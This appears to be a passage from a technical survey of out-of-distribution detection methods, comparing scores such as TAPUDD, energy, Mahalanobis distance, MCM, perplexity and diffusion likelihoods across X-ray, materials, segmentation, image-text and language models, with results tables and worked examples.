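Dua and colleagues tested TAPUDD on two tasks with the same hand X-rays, from patients aged up to 20. One network classified the patient's sex and the other predicted the patient's age. Both started as a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, with an added layer of 128 units followed by two outputs for sex or one for age. The researchers created the OOD inputs by multiplying the brightness of the test images by factors between 0 and 6.5.

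The table shows AUROC at some of these brightness levels. The ensemble consisted of ten separately trained networks.

| Brightness factor | Sex, MSP | Sex, TAPUDD | Age, TAPUDD | Age, ensemble | Age, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.914 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| 0.4 | 0.578 | 0.695 | 0.666 | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| 0.8 | 0.509 | 0.519 | 0.492 | 0.505 | 0.499 |
| 1.4 | 0.559 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.545 | 0.467 |
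| 2 | 0.675 | 0.808 | 0.917 | 0.758 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.258 |
| 6.5 | 0.840 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Average of all 20 levels | 0.698 | 0.815 | 0.843 | 0.778 | 0.310 |

For sex classification, energy averaged 0.697, almost the same as MSP. This would be expected if the two logits were close to opposites, since MSP and energy then rank inputs identically. The ordinary Mahalanobis score, which uses the class labels, averaged 0.813, so replacing the two labels with clusters did not reduce performance here.

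On age prediction, TAPUDD, which needs only one network, was much better than the ensemble at detecting moderate changes in brightness, and both were nearly perfect at extreme ones. The averages include the unmodified images, for which AUROC is 0.5 by definition, and half of the 20 levels at least double the brightness. Results on slightly overexposed X-rays are likely to be closer to the middle rows of the table than to the averages.

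Dropout did worse than chance because its predictions varied less on altered images than on normal ones. Reversing the score's sign would raise the average AUROC from 0.310 to 0.690, but an operator without OOD examples wouldn't know to do this. Predictions on altered images may converge towards a constant, which would make repeated runs give similar results, but Dua and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

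TAPUDD also works on classifiers, with mixed results. On CIFAR-10, it had a higher AUROC than energy on all six OOD datasets. The ordinary Mahalanobis score beat it on five of them, but Dua and colleagues had tuned that score with samples of the OOD data. On ImageNet, TAPUDD did worse than energy by AUROC and better by FPR95:

| Score on ImageNet | iNaturalist AUROC | Textures AUROC | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
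|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.886 | 0.758 | 0.828 | 70.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.596 | 0.750 | 0.673 | 82.7% |
| TAPUDD | 0.700 | 0.976 | 0.763 | 64.9% |

The missing class labels probably don't explain why TAPUDD trails energy on AUROC, because the Mahalanobis score uses the labels and did even worse. Dua and colleagues argue that TAPUDD is more reliable than energy because it ranks textures as the most unusual of the four OOD datasets, a ranking that matches human judgement and a plot of the features. But an operator also wants to detect photographs of unknown species, where TAPUDD was far behind.

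### Near-chance results on materials

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 post-hoc scores on graph neural networks that predict five physical properties of crystals: refractive index, resistance to shearing (shear modulus), resistance to compression (bulk modulus), formation energy and vibration frequency. These networks represent a crystal as a set of atoms and the connections between them.

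To create OOD data, Yu and colleagues divided the materials by simple rules, such as whether a material contains oxygen or whether it has a cubic structure. They trained the networks on the larger group and treated the smaller one as OOD. Five properties, four types of network and 15 rules give 300 combinations, of which 264 had enough data. They trained the networks with three random seeds and averaged the results.

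No score did much better than chance:

| Score | Mean AUROC | Settings with AUROC above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the closest training features | 0.531 | 13.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 20 | 0.512 | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis with cluster means | 0.513 | 8.5% |
| ViM's residual | 0.509 | 8.5% |
| Length of the feature vector | 0.500 | 6.1% |

FPR95 averaged more than 92% for every score for which the paper reported it. The paper left out MSP and energy because they have "no direct analogue" for a head that outputs a single number.

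Low AUROC could mean that the features don't contain the difference between ID and OOD materials, or that the scores don't use it. To distinguish these cases, Yu and colleagues trained probes on labelled ID and OOD features, as Li and colleagues did for image classifiers. They tested a linear probe and a small neural network on held-out examples.

They call a task method-bottlenecked if the linear probe's average AUROC is at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above the average of the 15 scores. The features then contain information that the scores miss. If the probe's AUROC is below 0.55, they call the task encoder-bottlenecked, since the probe can't find the information either.

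| Predicted property | Linear probe | Average of 15 scores | Cosine | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder |

The method bottleneck is the weaker finding. If one compares the probe with the cosine score instead of the average score, the gaps for refractive index and shear modulus are only 0.031 and 0.040, and neither task qualifies as a method bottleneck. Results also differ widely between rules, which the averages don't show. The probe did significantly better than chance in 16 of the 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of the 60 for shear modulus, but in some of these it separated the groups almost perfectly.

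The evidence for the encoder bottleneck is stronger. Replacing the linear probe with a more flexible neural network gave similar results. Yu and colleagues also compared the chemical composition of the ID and OOD materials directly. On the three encoder-bottlenecked tasks, probes on the features stayed close to chance even when the compositions of the input materials differed considerably.

They explain the split by the information each prediction requires. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so the encoder has to keep that information. Bulk modulus depends mostly on average bond stiffness and density, which the encoder can represent without recording the elements or the symmetry. Similarly, the classifier that learned to separate cats from vehicles lost the difference between cats and dogs because it didn't need it for that task.

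### When the shift doesn't affect the predictions

Some of the groups that Yu and colleagues treated as OOD may in practice be familiar to the network. In 111 of the 264 settings, the average prediction error was no higher on OOD materials than on ID ones. For example, one network's average error in refractive index was 0.569 on its ID materials and 0.397 on the hexagonal crystals it had never seen.

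For bulk modulus and formation energy, both encoder-bottlenecked, the average errors on ID and OOD materials were almost equal with all four types of network, so failing to detect these OOD groups might do little harm. But for vibration frequency, the average error was about 9% to 14% higher on OOD materials than on ID ones, depending on the network.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a rule doesn't necessarily produce out-of-distribution data. Highly symmetric crystals, for instance, tend to lie near the centre of the training distribution. As defined, the rules for cubic crystals and for high symmetry select the same materials, so only 14 of the 15 rules are distinct.

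To see whether detection is easier when the shift matters, they compared each score's AUROC with the logarithm of the ratio of OOD error to ID error:

log₁₀(error on OOD / error on ID)

In the 153 settings where the error rose, each increase of 1 in the base-10 logarithm of the error ratio went with an increase of about 0.60 in the cosine score's AUROC, so a doubling of the error corresponds to an AUROC about 0.18 higher. The error ratio explained 45% of the variation in AUROC across these settings, compared with 27% across all 264. An operator can't use this to predict whether detection will work, because calculating the error on OOD materials requires knowing their true properties.

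Even in the 153 settings where error rose, the cosine score's mean AUROC was only 0.549, and the linear probe reached 0.565.

The scores were somewhat better at finding bad predictions than at finding OOD materials. Yu and colleagues measured how much the error falls when the network declines to predict for the inputs with the worst scores. On their scale, random rejection gets 0 and rejecting the largest errors first gets 1. The eight scores they tested averaged between 0.14 and 0.37, though this test used only one of the three training seeds. The result suggests that a score can have some practical value even if it fails to identify which materials came from the excluded group.

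### Why the X-ray and materials results differ

The choice of score probably isn't the main reason TAPUDD did so well on X-rays. One of the 15 scores tested on materials was also a Mahalanobis distance to clusters from a Gaussian mixture, with the number of clusters chosen by a statistical criterion. It averaged 0.513, while TAPUDD averaged 0.843 on age prediction.

Multiplying the brightness of an X-ray changes almost the whole image, and a large change can make it unlike anything in the training set, whereas the rules for materials separate groups that may have similar structures and properties. TAPUDD was also close to chance when the change in brightness was small, with an AUROC of 0.551 at a factor of 0.6 and 0.578 at 1.2.

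The X-ray network also began with features from ImageNet. Dua and colleagues trained it to predict age at a learning rate of 0.00001, which may have left many of those features largely intact. The features could then respond to brightness even if brightness didn't help to predict age. The materials networks learned their features by training to predict a property, so they were less likely to retain information that didn't help to predict it.

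Neither study isolates the effect of predicting a number instead of a class. The two X-ray networks come closest to a controlled comparison, and TAPUDD did slightly better with the network that predicts age than with the one that predicts sex. But the learning rate for sex classification was 100 times higher, so training may have changed that network's features more. MOOD has no classifiers trained on the same materials, and Yu and colleagues say that results might differ for classification.

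A more direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same materials, once to predict a property's value and once to predict which of several ranges the value falls in. Applying the same distance scores to both trained networks would show how much predicting a number instead of a range affects out-of-distribution detection.

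## Segmentation, object detection, image-text and language models

Segmentation networks, object detectors, image-text models and language models all contain a softmax, so one can compute MSP, entropy and energy for each. What these scores measure depends on which labels the softmax is taken over.

| Model | Competing labels | What high confidence indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Classes for one pixel | The pixel's class is clear |
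| Object detection | Classes for one box | The object's class is clear, wherever the box lies |
| Image-text | Text prompts chosen by the user | One prompt fits the image better than the others |
| Language | Possible next tokens (words or parts of words) | The text so far leaves little choice |

### A classifier at every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Its encoder produces a feature vector for each pixel, and the same head turns each vector into logits. Applying the energy formula to each pixel's logits gives that pixel's energy, E, so the image gets a map of scores instead of one number. A network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes, produces 19 logits per pixel. Low confidence in part of the map may come from lost cargo on the road, or from the edge between road and pavement, where the right class is unclear although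 both are familiar.

OOD pixels are usually rare, so AUROC can be high even when most flagged pixels are false alarms. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of flagged pixels that are OOD. They define FPR95 as the share of ID pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD pixels.

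*Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) reports these results for a Cityscapes network. The Lost & Found and Road Anomaly datasets both contain unexpected objects in road scenes.

| Score | Lost & Found AUROC | Lost & Found AUPRC | Lost & Found FPR95 | Road Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.893 | 4.6% | 40.6% | 0.675 |
| Maximum logit | 0.934 | 14.6% | 42.2% | 0.728 |
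| Energy | 0.937 | 16.1% | 41.8% | 0.734 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.968 | 56.6% | 11.2% | 0.629 |

On Lost & Found, the Mahalanobis distance was far better than the logit-based scores, but on Road Anomaly it was the worst of the four. According to Shoeb and colleagues, Road Anomaly differs considerably from Cityscapes in the camera's viewpoint and height. Ordinary road pixels may therefore have unusual features too, so a distance score would flag them along with the obstacles.

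### Class imbalance and the balanced-energy correction

Fine-tuning with outliers can widen the energy gap between ID and OOD pixels. To obtain outlier pixels, researchers cut objects out of MS-COCO photographs and paste them into street scenes. The trained network assigns far more of these pixels to some of its 19 classes, such as road, than to others. The ordinary energy penalty sets the same minimum energy target for every outlier pixel, whichever class the network confuses it with. Choi and colleagues argue that the penalty should be stronger for classes that the network more often confuses with outliers.

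1. Run the trained network on pasted objects from 10,000 scenes and record the share of outlier pixels that it assigns to each class.
2. Raise each share to a power γ and rescale the results to sum to one. Call them P_k.
3. For each outlier pixel, compute Z = Σ_k p_k P_k. This is large when the network assigns the pixel to a class that attracts many outliers.
4. Fine-tune with the usual penalty on ID pixels, but change the outlier penalty to Z · max(0, m_out + αZ − E)².

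The paper prints the difference in step 4 with the opposite sign, which would penalize outliers for having high energy. The version here matches the original energy loss and the paper's description.

Suppose P_k is 0.6 for road and 0.1 for bicycle, α is 5 and m_out is −6. Two outlier pixels both have an energy of −8. The network classifies the first as road and the second as bicycle, each with probability 1. The ordinary penalty is 4 for each. The balanced penalty is 0.6 · 5² = 15 for the first and 0.1 · 2.5² = 0.625 for the second.

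Corrections for class imbalance more often give extra weight to rare classes, and this one does the reverse. A possible justification is that an obstacle on a road is also likely to be mistaken for road in deployment, so that is where a larger energy gap helps most. Choi and colleagues tested the opposite weighting as well. It raised FPR95 on Lost & Found from 8.2% to 31.3%, while the balanced version lowered it:

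| Energy score | Lost & Found AUPRC | Lost & Found FPR95 | Road Anomaly AUPRC | Road Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.1% | 41.8% | 19.5% | 70.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6% | 8.2% | 32.6% | 53.0% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 54.6% | 6.7% | 34.9% | 46.6% |

They compared several values of γ on the same Lost & Found validation images, which may make the result there look better than it is. But the correction also helped on the benchmark's separate test set. It lowered FPR95 from 7.6% to 3.8% when added to PEBAL, another method that trains on outliers with an energy loss. For image classifiers, the correction helped more when the ID training data was imbalanced. FPR95 fell from 33.8% to 30.6% with a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others, but only from 14.8% to 14.5% with the ordinary version.

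Training on pasted objects doesn't always carry over to other roads. On a benchmark of road obstacles that includes night scenes and snow, Shoeb and colleagues list an AUPRC of 5.0% for PEBAL, which trains on pasted objects, and 15.7% for plain MSP. The encoder also matters. With a DINOv2 encoder and no outlier training, softmax entropy and the maximum logit both reached 42.7%. Training the same network to have high entropy on pasted objects raised AUPRC to 81.5%.

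### Boxes and their classes

An object detector draws boxes around objects and names what each box contains. In Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, two branches take the same features as input for each candidate region. The class branch is a classification head, and the box branch predicts the box's position and size.

MSP and energy use only the class logits, so changing the box branch's weights would move the boxes without changing their scores. A detector can therefore classify a pedestrian confidently and receive a high score even if its box covers only half of the body. Softmax scores can't be applied to the box branch, because it predicts continuous values rather than scores for a set of classes.

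The detector may also draw no box. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, note that a model may misclassify an object of an unfamiliar kind or ignore it. Faster R-CNN's class branch includes a background class, and the detector discards regions that it assigns to this class. A kangaroo that it classifies as background has no box to score, so good detection results on predicted boxes don't measure how many objects the detector missed.

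### AbeT

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, tested the same change to the head in classification, detection and segmentation. Their method, AbeT, replaces each logit with g_k(x) / T(x). Here g_k(x) is the cosine between the features and the head's weights for class k, and T(x) is a temperature between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set for each input. The score is

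AbeT(x) = log Σ_k exp(g_k(x) / T(x))

The usual energy formula would also multiply the logarithm by T(x). LeVine and colleagues leave this factor out because it works against the rest of the score. A low temperature makes the logits larger, but the factor then shrinks the result again. The effect is easy to see with three classes:

| Input | Cosines | T(x) | With the factor | AbeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
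| ID | (0.9, 0.1, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| OOD | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.88 |

With the factor, the OOD input ranks slightly above the ID input, and without it the ID input is clearly ahead.

The network learns T(x) from ID data alone, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The loss favours a low temperature where the prediction is right and a high one where it is wrong. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the network then treats OOD inputs like the training examples it misclassified. If so, AbeT measures how likely a mistake is, and it should have trouble telling OOD inputs from misclassified ID inputs. They found that its failures were concentrated on misclassified ID inputs, as were those of every other method they tested.

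These are the FPR95 values for classification, averaged over four OOD datasets:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.5% | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Energy | 39.7% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Energy with ASH | 20.0% | 37.6% | 16.7% |
| AbeT | 12.5% | 31.1% | 40.0% |
| AbeT with ASH | 10.9% | 30.6% | 3.7% |

The paper's headline result is a 43.43% relative reduction in FPR95 compared with earlier methods. This is an average over the three training datasets, using whichever combination of AbeT with another method did best on each. On ImageNet, AbeT alone did much worse than energy with ASH. AbeT requires training the network with the new head, so it isn't a post-hoc score.

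For detection, LeVine and colleagues attached the cosine logits and the learned temperature to Faster R-CNN's class branch and scored each predicted box. They report a 5.15% increase in AUROC over the previous best method, with a comparable FPR95. For segmentation, they scored each pixel and report a 41.48% reduction in FPR95 and a 34.20% increase in AUPRC. The detector also got better at finding familiar objects, which they attribute to lower confidence in false detections. This improvement also comes from the class branch, and the OOD score contains no information about errors in the box.

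### A head made of text prompts

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training brings the features of an image close to those of its caption. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), which uses the text encoder to build a classification head without training one.

1. Write a prompt such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each class name.
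2. Encode each prompt and scale its features to unit length. These vectors take the place of the rows of the weight matrix W.
3. Encode the image, scale its features to unit length and compute the cosine s_k with each prompt.
4. Apply a softmax to s_k / τ, where τ is a temperature, and use the largest probability as the score.

MCM is therefore MSP with a head made of text. Ming and colleagues mostly set τ to 1. Cosines between images and prompts differ by only a few tenths at most, so the K probabilities are almost equal, and

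MCM(x) ≈ (1 / K) (1 + s_max − s̄)

where s_max is the largest cosine and s̄ is the average. For a fixed list of prompts, MCM thus ranks images by almost the same gap as ODIN does at high temperatures. It measures how much better the best prompt fits than the average one, as the following example with three prompts shows:

| Image | Cosines | Largest cosine | MCM | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
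| ID | (0.30, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.30 | 0.356 | 1.33 |
| OOD | (0.30, 0.29, 0.28) | 0.30 | 0.337 | 1.39 |

The largest cosine can't separate the two images, and energy ranks them in the wrong order because at this temperature it mostly follows the average cosine. Ming and colleagues observed that the cosines of OOD images are fairly uniform across prompts. On ImageNet-1K, average FPR95 was 69.1% with the largest cosine and 42.7% with MCM. On simpler tasks the softmax made little difference, and it raised FPR95 from 0.1% to 1.7% for a list of pet breeds.

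They also prove that the softmax can't raise FPR95 when τ is above a bound, provided that an OOD image's cosines are sufficiently uniform. For one pair of datasets with 100 classes, they estimate this bound at 0.65, well below 1. But their estimate uses an MCM threshold rounded to 0.011. With 0.0105, which rounds to the same number, the bound would be about 1.25. The measured drop in FPR95 for this pair, 22.6 percentage points, is better evidence than the bound.

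### How the list of prompts changes the score

The list of prompts defines which images count as OOD. CLIP's training set of 400 million image-text pairs probably includes many wolves, but a photograph of a wolf is OOD if the list doesn't include wolves. MCM measures how well an image fits the list, not how similar it is to CLIP's training data.

Changing one prompt can change the score of an ID image. Suppose the ID image in the example shows a dog and the prompts name a dog, a car and a spoon. Replacing "spoon" with "wolf", which has a cosine of 0.29 with the image, lowers MCM from 0.356 to 0.345. The score falls because "wolf" matches the image more closely than "spoon" did, although the image is the same. Adding prompts also lowers the typical score, which is close to 1/K for K prompts, so the operator has to choose a new threshold whenever the list changes.

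Average FPR95 over four OOD datasets rose with the number of ImageNet classes in the list:

| Classes in the list | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from ImageNet | 0.3% | 0.998 |
| 20 from ImageNet | 2.6% | 0.993 |
| 100 from ImageNet | 32.6% | 0.945 |
| All 1,000 from ImageNet | 42.7% | 0.908 |

FPR95 depends on more than the length of the class list. It was 7.1% with a list of 200 bird species, far below its value for 100 varied ImageNet classes. Even a long list on one subject has no good match for most other images, while a varied list probably contains something similar to almost any photograph.

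The wording of the prompts has a smaller effect. Averaging the text features of five prompts per class, such as "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", lowered ImageNet FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2% with a larger version of CLIP. Five prompts did slightly better than 80.

When labelled images are available, training a head can still be worthwhile. Ming and colleagues trained a linear head on the larger CLIP's fixed image features. On ImageNet, the head's energy score had an FPR95 of 29.4%, compared with 38.2% for MCM, and the head's classification accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 73.3%. MSP from the same head had a much worse FPR95 of 53.7%.

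Using a single feature vector for the whole image is a drawback when the image shows several objects. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a weighted score from local image features. An operator can adjust the weight to choose which mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar objects to accept as in-distribution.

### Next-token uncertainty and perplexity

A language model classifies too, but its classes are the tokens that could come next. One can compute MSP, entropy or energy at each position. For a whole text y₁ … y_n, the usual measure is perplexity:

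PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x))

Here x is the input, if there is one, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before y_t. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1, and rises as the tokens become less probable under the model. The OOD score is the negative of the perplexity.

A language model can be uncertain about the next token even when the input is familiar. After "The capital of France is", one word is much more likely than the others, but "Yesterday I bought a" has hundreds of sensible continuations. If 50 were equally likely, a perfect model would have an entropy of log 50, or 3.9 nats. Synonyms also increase uncertainty. A model that gives "film" and "movie" a probability of 0.5 each has an MSP of 0.5, even though both words have the same meaning.

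The opposite error, scoring an unfamiliar input as familiar, can occur when a model answers with a stock phrase. The model predicts each token from the input and the earlier tokens, so once the phrase has begun, the rest is easy to predict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports this error in a model trained to summarize BBC articles, which often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles. If the probabilities of these four words were 0.4, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, the perplexity would be 1.28. A good summary whose words each had a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, so it would score as less familiar.

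### Embedding distances in language models

Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with distances between embeddings, the features inside the model. They tested a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC articles and an English-to-French translation model, each with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The relative version of their distance-based score takes four steps to compute.

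1. Average the encoder's last-layer features over all input tokens to get an input embedding. Average the decoder's over all output tokens to get an output embedding.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the correct training outputs.
3. Fit background Gaussians to a broad collection of web text and to the model's own outputs for that text.
4. For a new input or output, subtract the squared Mahalanobis distance to the background from the distance to the training data, and reverse the sign.

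This method needs no class labels. The background comes from different data, so the relative distance still varies between inputs without labels. However, the method requires a suitable collection of general text.

The AUROC values below are for summarization. The first two OOD datasets contain news from other publishers, and the last two contain Reddit stories and casual dialogues.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum dialogues |
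|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative input distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative output distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity ranked CNN and Daily Mail articles as more familiar than BBC articles more often than not. It still worked fairly well on Reddit stories and dialogues. In translation it was weaker, with an AUROC between 0.343 and 0.657 on nine test sets. The lowest value was for texts about information technology, where the relative input distance reached 0.959.

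The distances also failed on legal texts, where the relative input distance had an AUROC of 0.389. Ren and colleagues found that these texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so they may have been only slightly unfamiliar. Perplexity was also a reasonable guide to output quality for familiar inputs, but when the inputs had shifted, combining it with the embedding score predicted quality much better than perplexity alone.

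### Text classifiers and the perplexity of the input

A language model's perplexity on the input, rather than on a generated answer, can also measure how unusual the input is. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the ID texts and used its perplexity as an OOD score. They compared this score with scores from RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned as a text classifier. In some tests, the OOD texts belonged to the same classes as the ID texts but came from a different source, such as film reviews from another website. In the others, they belonged to new classes.

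| Score | New source, AUROC | New source, FPR95 | New classes, AUROC | New classes, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.655 | 88.9% | 0.778 | 56.9% |
| Energy | 0.649 | 89.1% | 0.786 | 54.2% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.743 | 65.8% | 0.610 | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 0.933 | 29.9% | 0.742 | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 0.723 | 81.0% | 0.885 | 33.9% |

Input perplexity depends on wording and style, so it was better than MSP at detecting text from a new source and worse at detecting new classes. Similarly, RoBERTa's features were better for detecting a new source before fine-tuning and better for detecting new classes afterwards. Fine-tuning separated the classes but removed other information about the text. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two collections of film reviews, whose average lengths are 19 and 230 tokens. As RoBERTa learned to classify the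 short reviews, its features became less informative about sentence length, and the long reviews became harder to detect.

To fix this, they standardize the Mahalanobis distances from before and after fine-tuning and average them. Across all eight tests, this lowered FPR95 by 8.1 percentage points compared with the best earlier method.

### A sparse-autoencoder score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, compared next-token entropy and the Mahalanobis distance with a score based on a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a small number of active features, chosen from a large set. They call their score "energy", but it isn't the energy of the logits:

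F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ_i a_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here h is the activation vector for one token and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The scale s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, a_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature is active in training. The first term is large when the autoencoder can't rebuild the activations well. The second is large when rarely used features are active. A feature that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, while one that is active half the time adds nothing. High values indicate OOD inputs, so the sign needs reversing to match the other scores.

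The formula contains no logits and no list of tokens. It does require a trained autoencoder and access to the model's activations.

For a controlled test, Suresh and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on simple stories without typing errors. It read the text one character at a time. They then added a typo to 20% or 80% of the words and measured how well each score separated the altered stories from the originals:

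| Score | AUROC, 20% typos | AUROC, 80% typos |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.815 | 0.999 |

Both scores based on activations did much better than entropy. The autoencoder did somewhat better than the Mahalanobis distance, but the difference nearly vanished when typos were frequent. At 20% typos, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero (−0.07), so they apparently depended on different properties of the text and might work better together.

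The altered stories are clearly OOD for the small model, which had seen almost no typos, but this is much less certain for a model trained on internet text. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding typos to 80% of the words raised the average autoencoder score from 772 to 859, but the scores for clean and altered stories overlapped more than with the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute the greater overlap to Llama's larger and more varied training data, which makes typos less unfamiliar.

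## Scores that need no set of classes

Without competing logits, a score must use other information. Some scores come from a second model that learns what the training data look like. Others measure how firmly the training data determine a prediction, or track a task-specific quantity, such as how close a robot is to finishing its job. Most of these scores require extra training, and all require some data from normal operation.

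### Density models

A density model estimates p(x), the density of the training data at x, and log p(x) serves as the score. This score needs no labels or trained classifier. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that density models can give some OOD images a higher likelihood than ID images. Glow, for example, has an AUROC of 0.05 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

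Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the wrong ranking to the likelihood's sensitivity to low-level statistics. Contrast is a simple case. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in the training data each number independently follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

log p(x) = constant − ½ ‖x‖²

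A typical training image has ‖x‖² of about 3,072. An image with half the contrast has ‖x‖² of about 768, so its log density is higher by about 1,152, even though almost no training image has so little contrast.

A typicality test instead checks whether log p(x) is close to its usual value, and it would flag the low-contrast image. It would still miss an image that is unusual in some other way but has an ordinary density.

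### What diffusion models add

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it generates new samples by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. The same network can be used to compute several OOD scores. One is the input's likelihood, calculated along a deterministic path from the input to noise. Another is how sharply this path bends. A third is the difference between the input and the model's output after noise is added to the input and the model removes it.

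DISC, a method by Jaziri and colleagues, combines measurements from several noise levels. With a model trained on butterflies, a structural similarity measure separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from normal ones. A perceptual similarity measure responded strongly to CIFAR images but much less to the blacked-out ones. Keeping the measurements separate can therefore show what kind of shift has occurred. Jaziri and colleagues report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors on image and tabular data, and also identifies the type of shift.

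They support this design with a proof that a single number can't distinguish all kinds of shift. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over a square and the score is the horizontal position. One shift moves all inputs into the top half and another moves them into the bottom half. Neither changes their horizontal positions, so the scores have the same distribution in all three cases. But the same argument applies to a list of measurements whenever different inputs can produce the same list, so the case for DISC comes from its experiments.

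### Scoring an input together with the prediction

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, use a diffusion model to score an input and a regression model's prediction as a pair. They developed this for scientific problems, such as predicting how a fluid will move. The method has four steps.

1. Train a diffusion model on the training pairs (x, y), treating each pair as one object. The regression model plays no part in this.
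2. For a new input x, run the regression model to get its prediction ŷ.
3. Follow the diffusion model's path from (x, ŷ) to noise and calculate log p(x, ŷ), which is the score.
4. Flag the input if the score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small set of training examples. In a test on predicting waves, the threshold became more stable as Raonić and colleagues increased this set from 4 to 128 examples.

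The score has two parts:

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

The first part is the likelihood of the input, and the second depends on the task. Raonić and colleagues illustrate the second with a function that varies slowly for negative x and oscillates rapidly for positive x. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so p(x) is 0.5 everywhere in that range. A small network learned the slow half well but predicted little more than the average on the fast half. Suppose p(ŷ | x) is 8 on the slow half, where y hardly varies around the curve, and 0.5 on the fast half, where y could be almost anything between −1 and 1. The joint score is then log 4 = 1.39 on the slow half and log 0.25 = −1.39 on the fast half, even though p(x) is the same on both.

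Raonić and colleagues report a strong correlation between this score and the prediction error. They show it in scatter plots and don't give a coefficient. One randomly chosen example from each of their six fluid-flow datasets gives an idea of the relationship:

| Initial flow | Used in training | Joint log-likelihood | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian | No | 5.59 | 0.012 |
| Piecewise constant | No | 5.51 | 0.020 |
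| Shear layer | Yes | 5.48 | 0.019 |
| Gaussian vortices | Yes | 5.47 | 0.037 |
| Sine waves, moderate | No | 5.26 | 0.078 |
| Sine waves | Yes | 4.99 | 0.451 |

The score ranks the flows by error, with only one neighbouring pair out of order. It does not indicate whether the model trained on that kind of flow. The two highest scores belong to flows absent from training, and the lowest belongs to one that was included but too difficult to learn from the available examples.

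The likelihood of the input alone was highest for the sine waves, where the errors were largest. In this test, decisions to accept or flag an input matched the size of the error 94.7% of the time when based on the joint score and 40.4% when based on the input's likelihood. Of the predictions with large errors, 51.8% were accepted using the input's likelihood and 2.4% using the joint score.

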